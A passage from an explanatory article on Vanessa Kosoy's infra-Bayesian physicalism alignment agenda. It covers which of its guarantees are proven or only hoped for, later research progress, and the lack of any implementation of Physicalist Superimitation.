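| Similar beliefs in the machine and the user | Informal conjecture |
| A guarantee that the whole plan is safe | Hoped for |

The proofs are mostly about the step that finds running programs. They show that the bridge transform behaves sensibly, for example that a more informative hypothesis never leads to less definite conclusions about which programs are running. They don't show that a physicalist machine would learn quickly, or that it would recognize a person it observed. Kosoy and Appel said in their original article that they had not yet proved such a guarantee about learning.

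Kosoy's review after October 2024 lists progress in several other areas. Gergely Szűcs had used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics and was studying hidden rewards. Kosoy had published a paper on infra-Bayesian learning in simple repeated choices, and Appel had made substantial progress on learning guarantees for the wider theory. Others had worked on bargaining between agents and on the running time of programs. The search for a compact language in which a machine could describe the world and still plan efficiently was "still very much open", although Kosoy had some preliminary results. She thought the shortage of competent researchers was still the main constraint.

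None of the work in that review implements Physicalist Superimitation, and no implementation seems to have appeared since, even for a toy world. This fits Kosoy's plan, which starts with fairly good solutions to the basic problems of agency. Next comes a rigorous toy model with completely unrealistic assumptions, and then a model that someone could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped and they had a hundred years to spare. A practical version would come only after that. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time.
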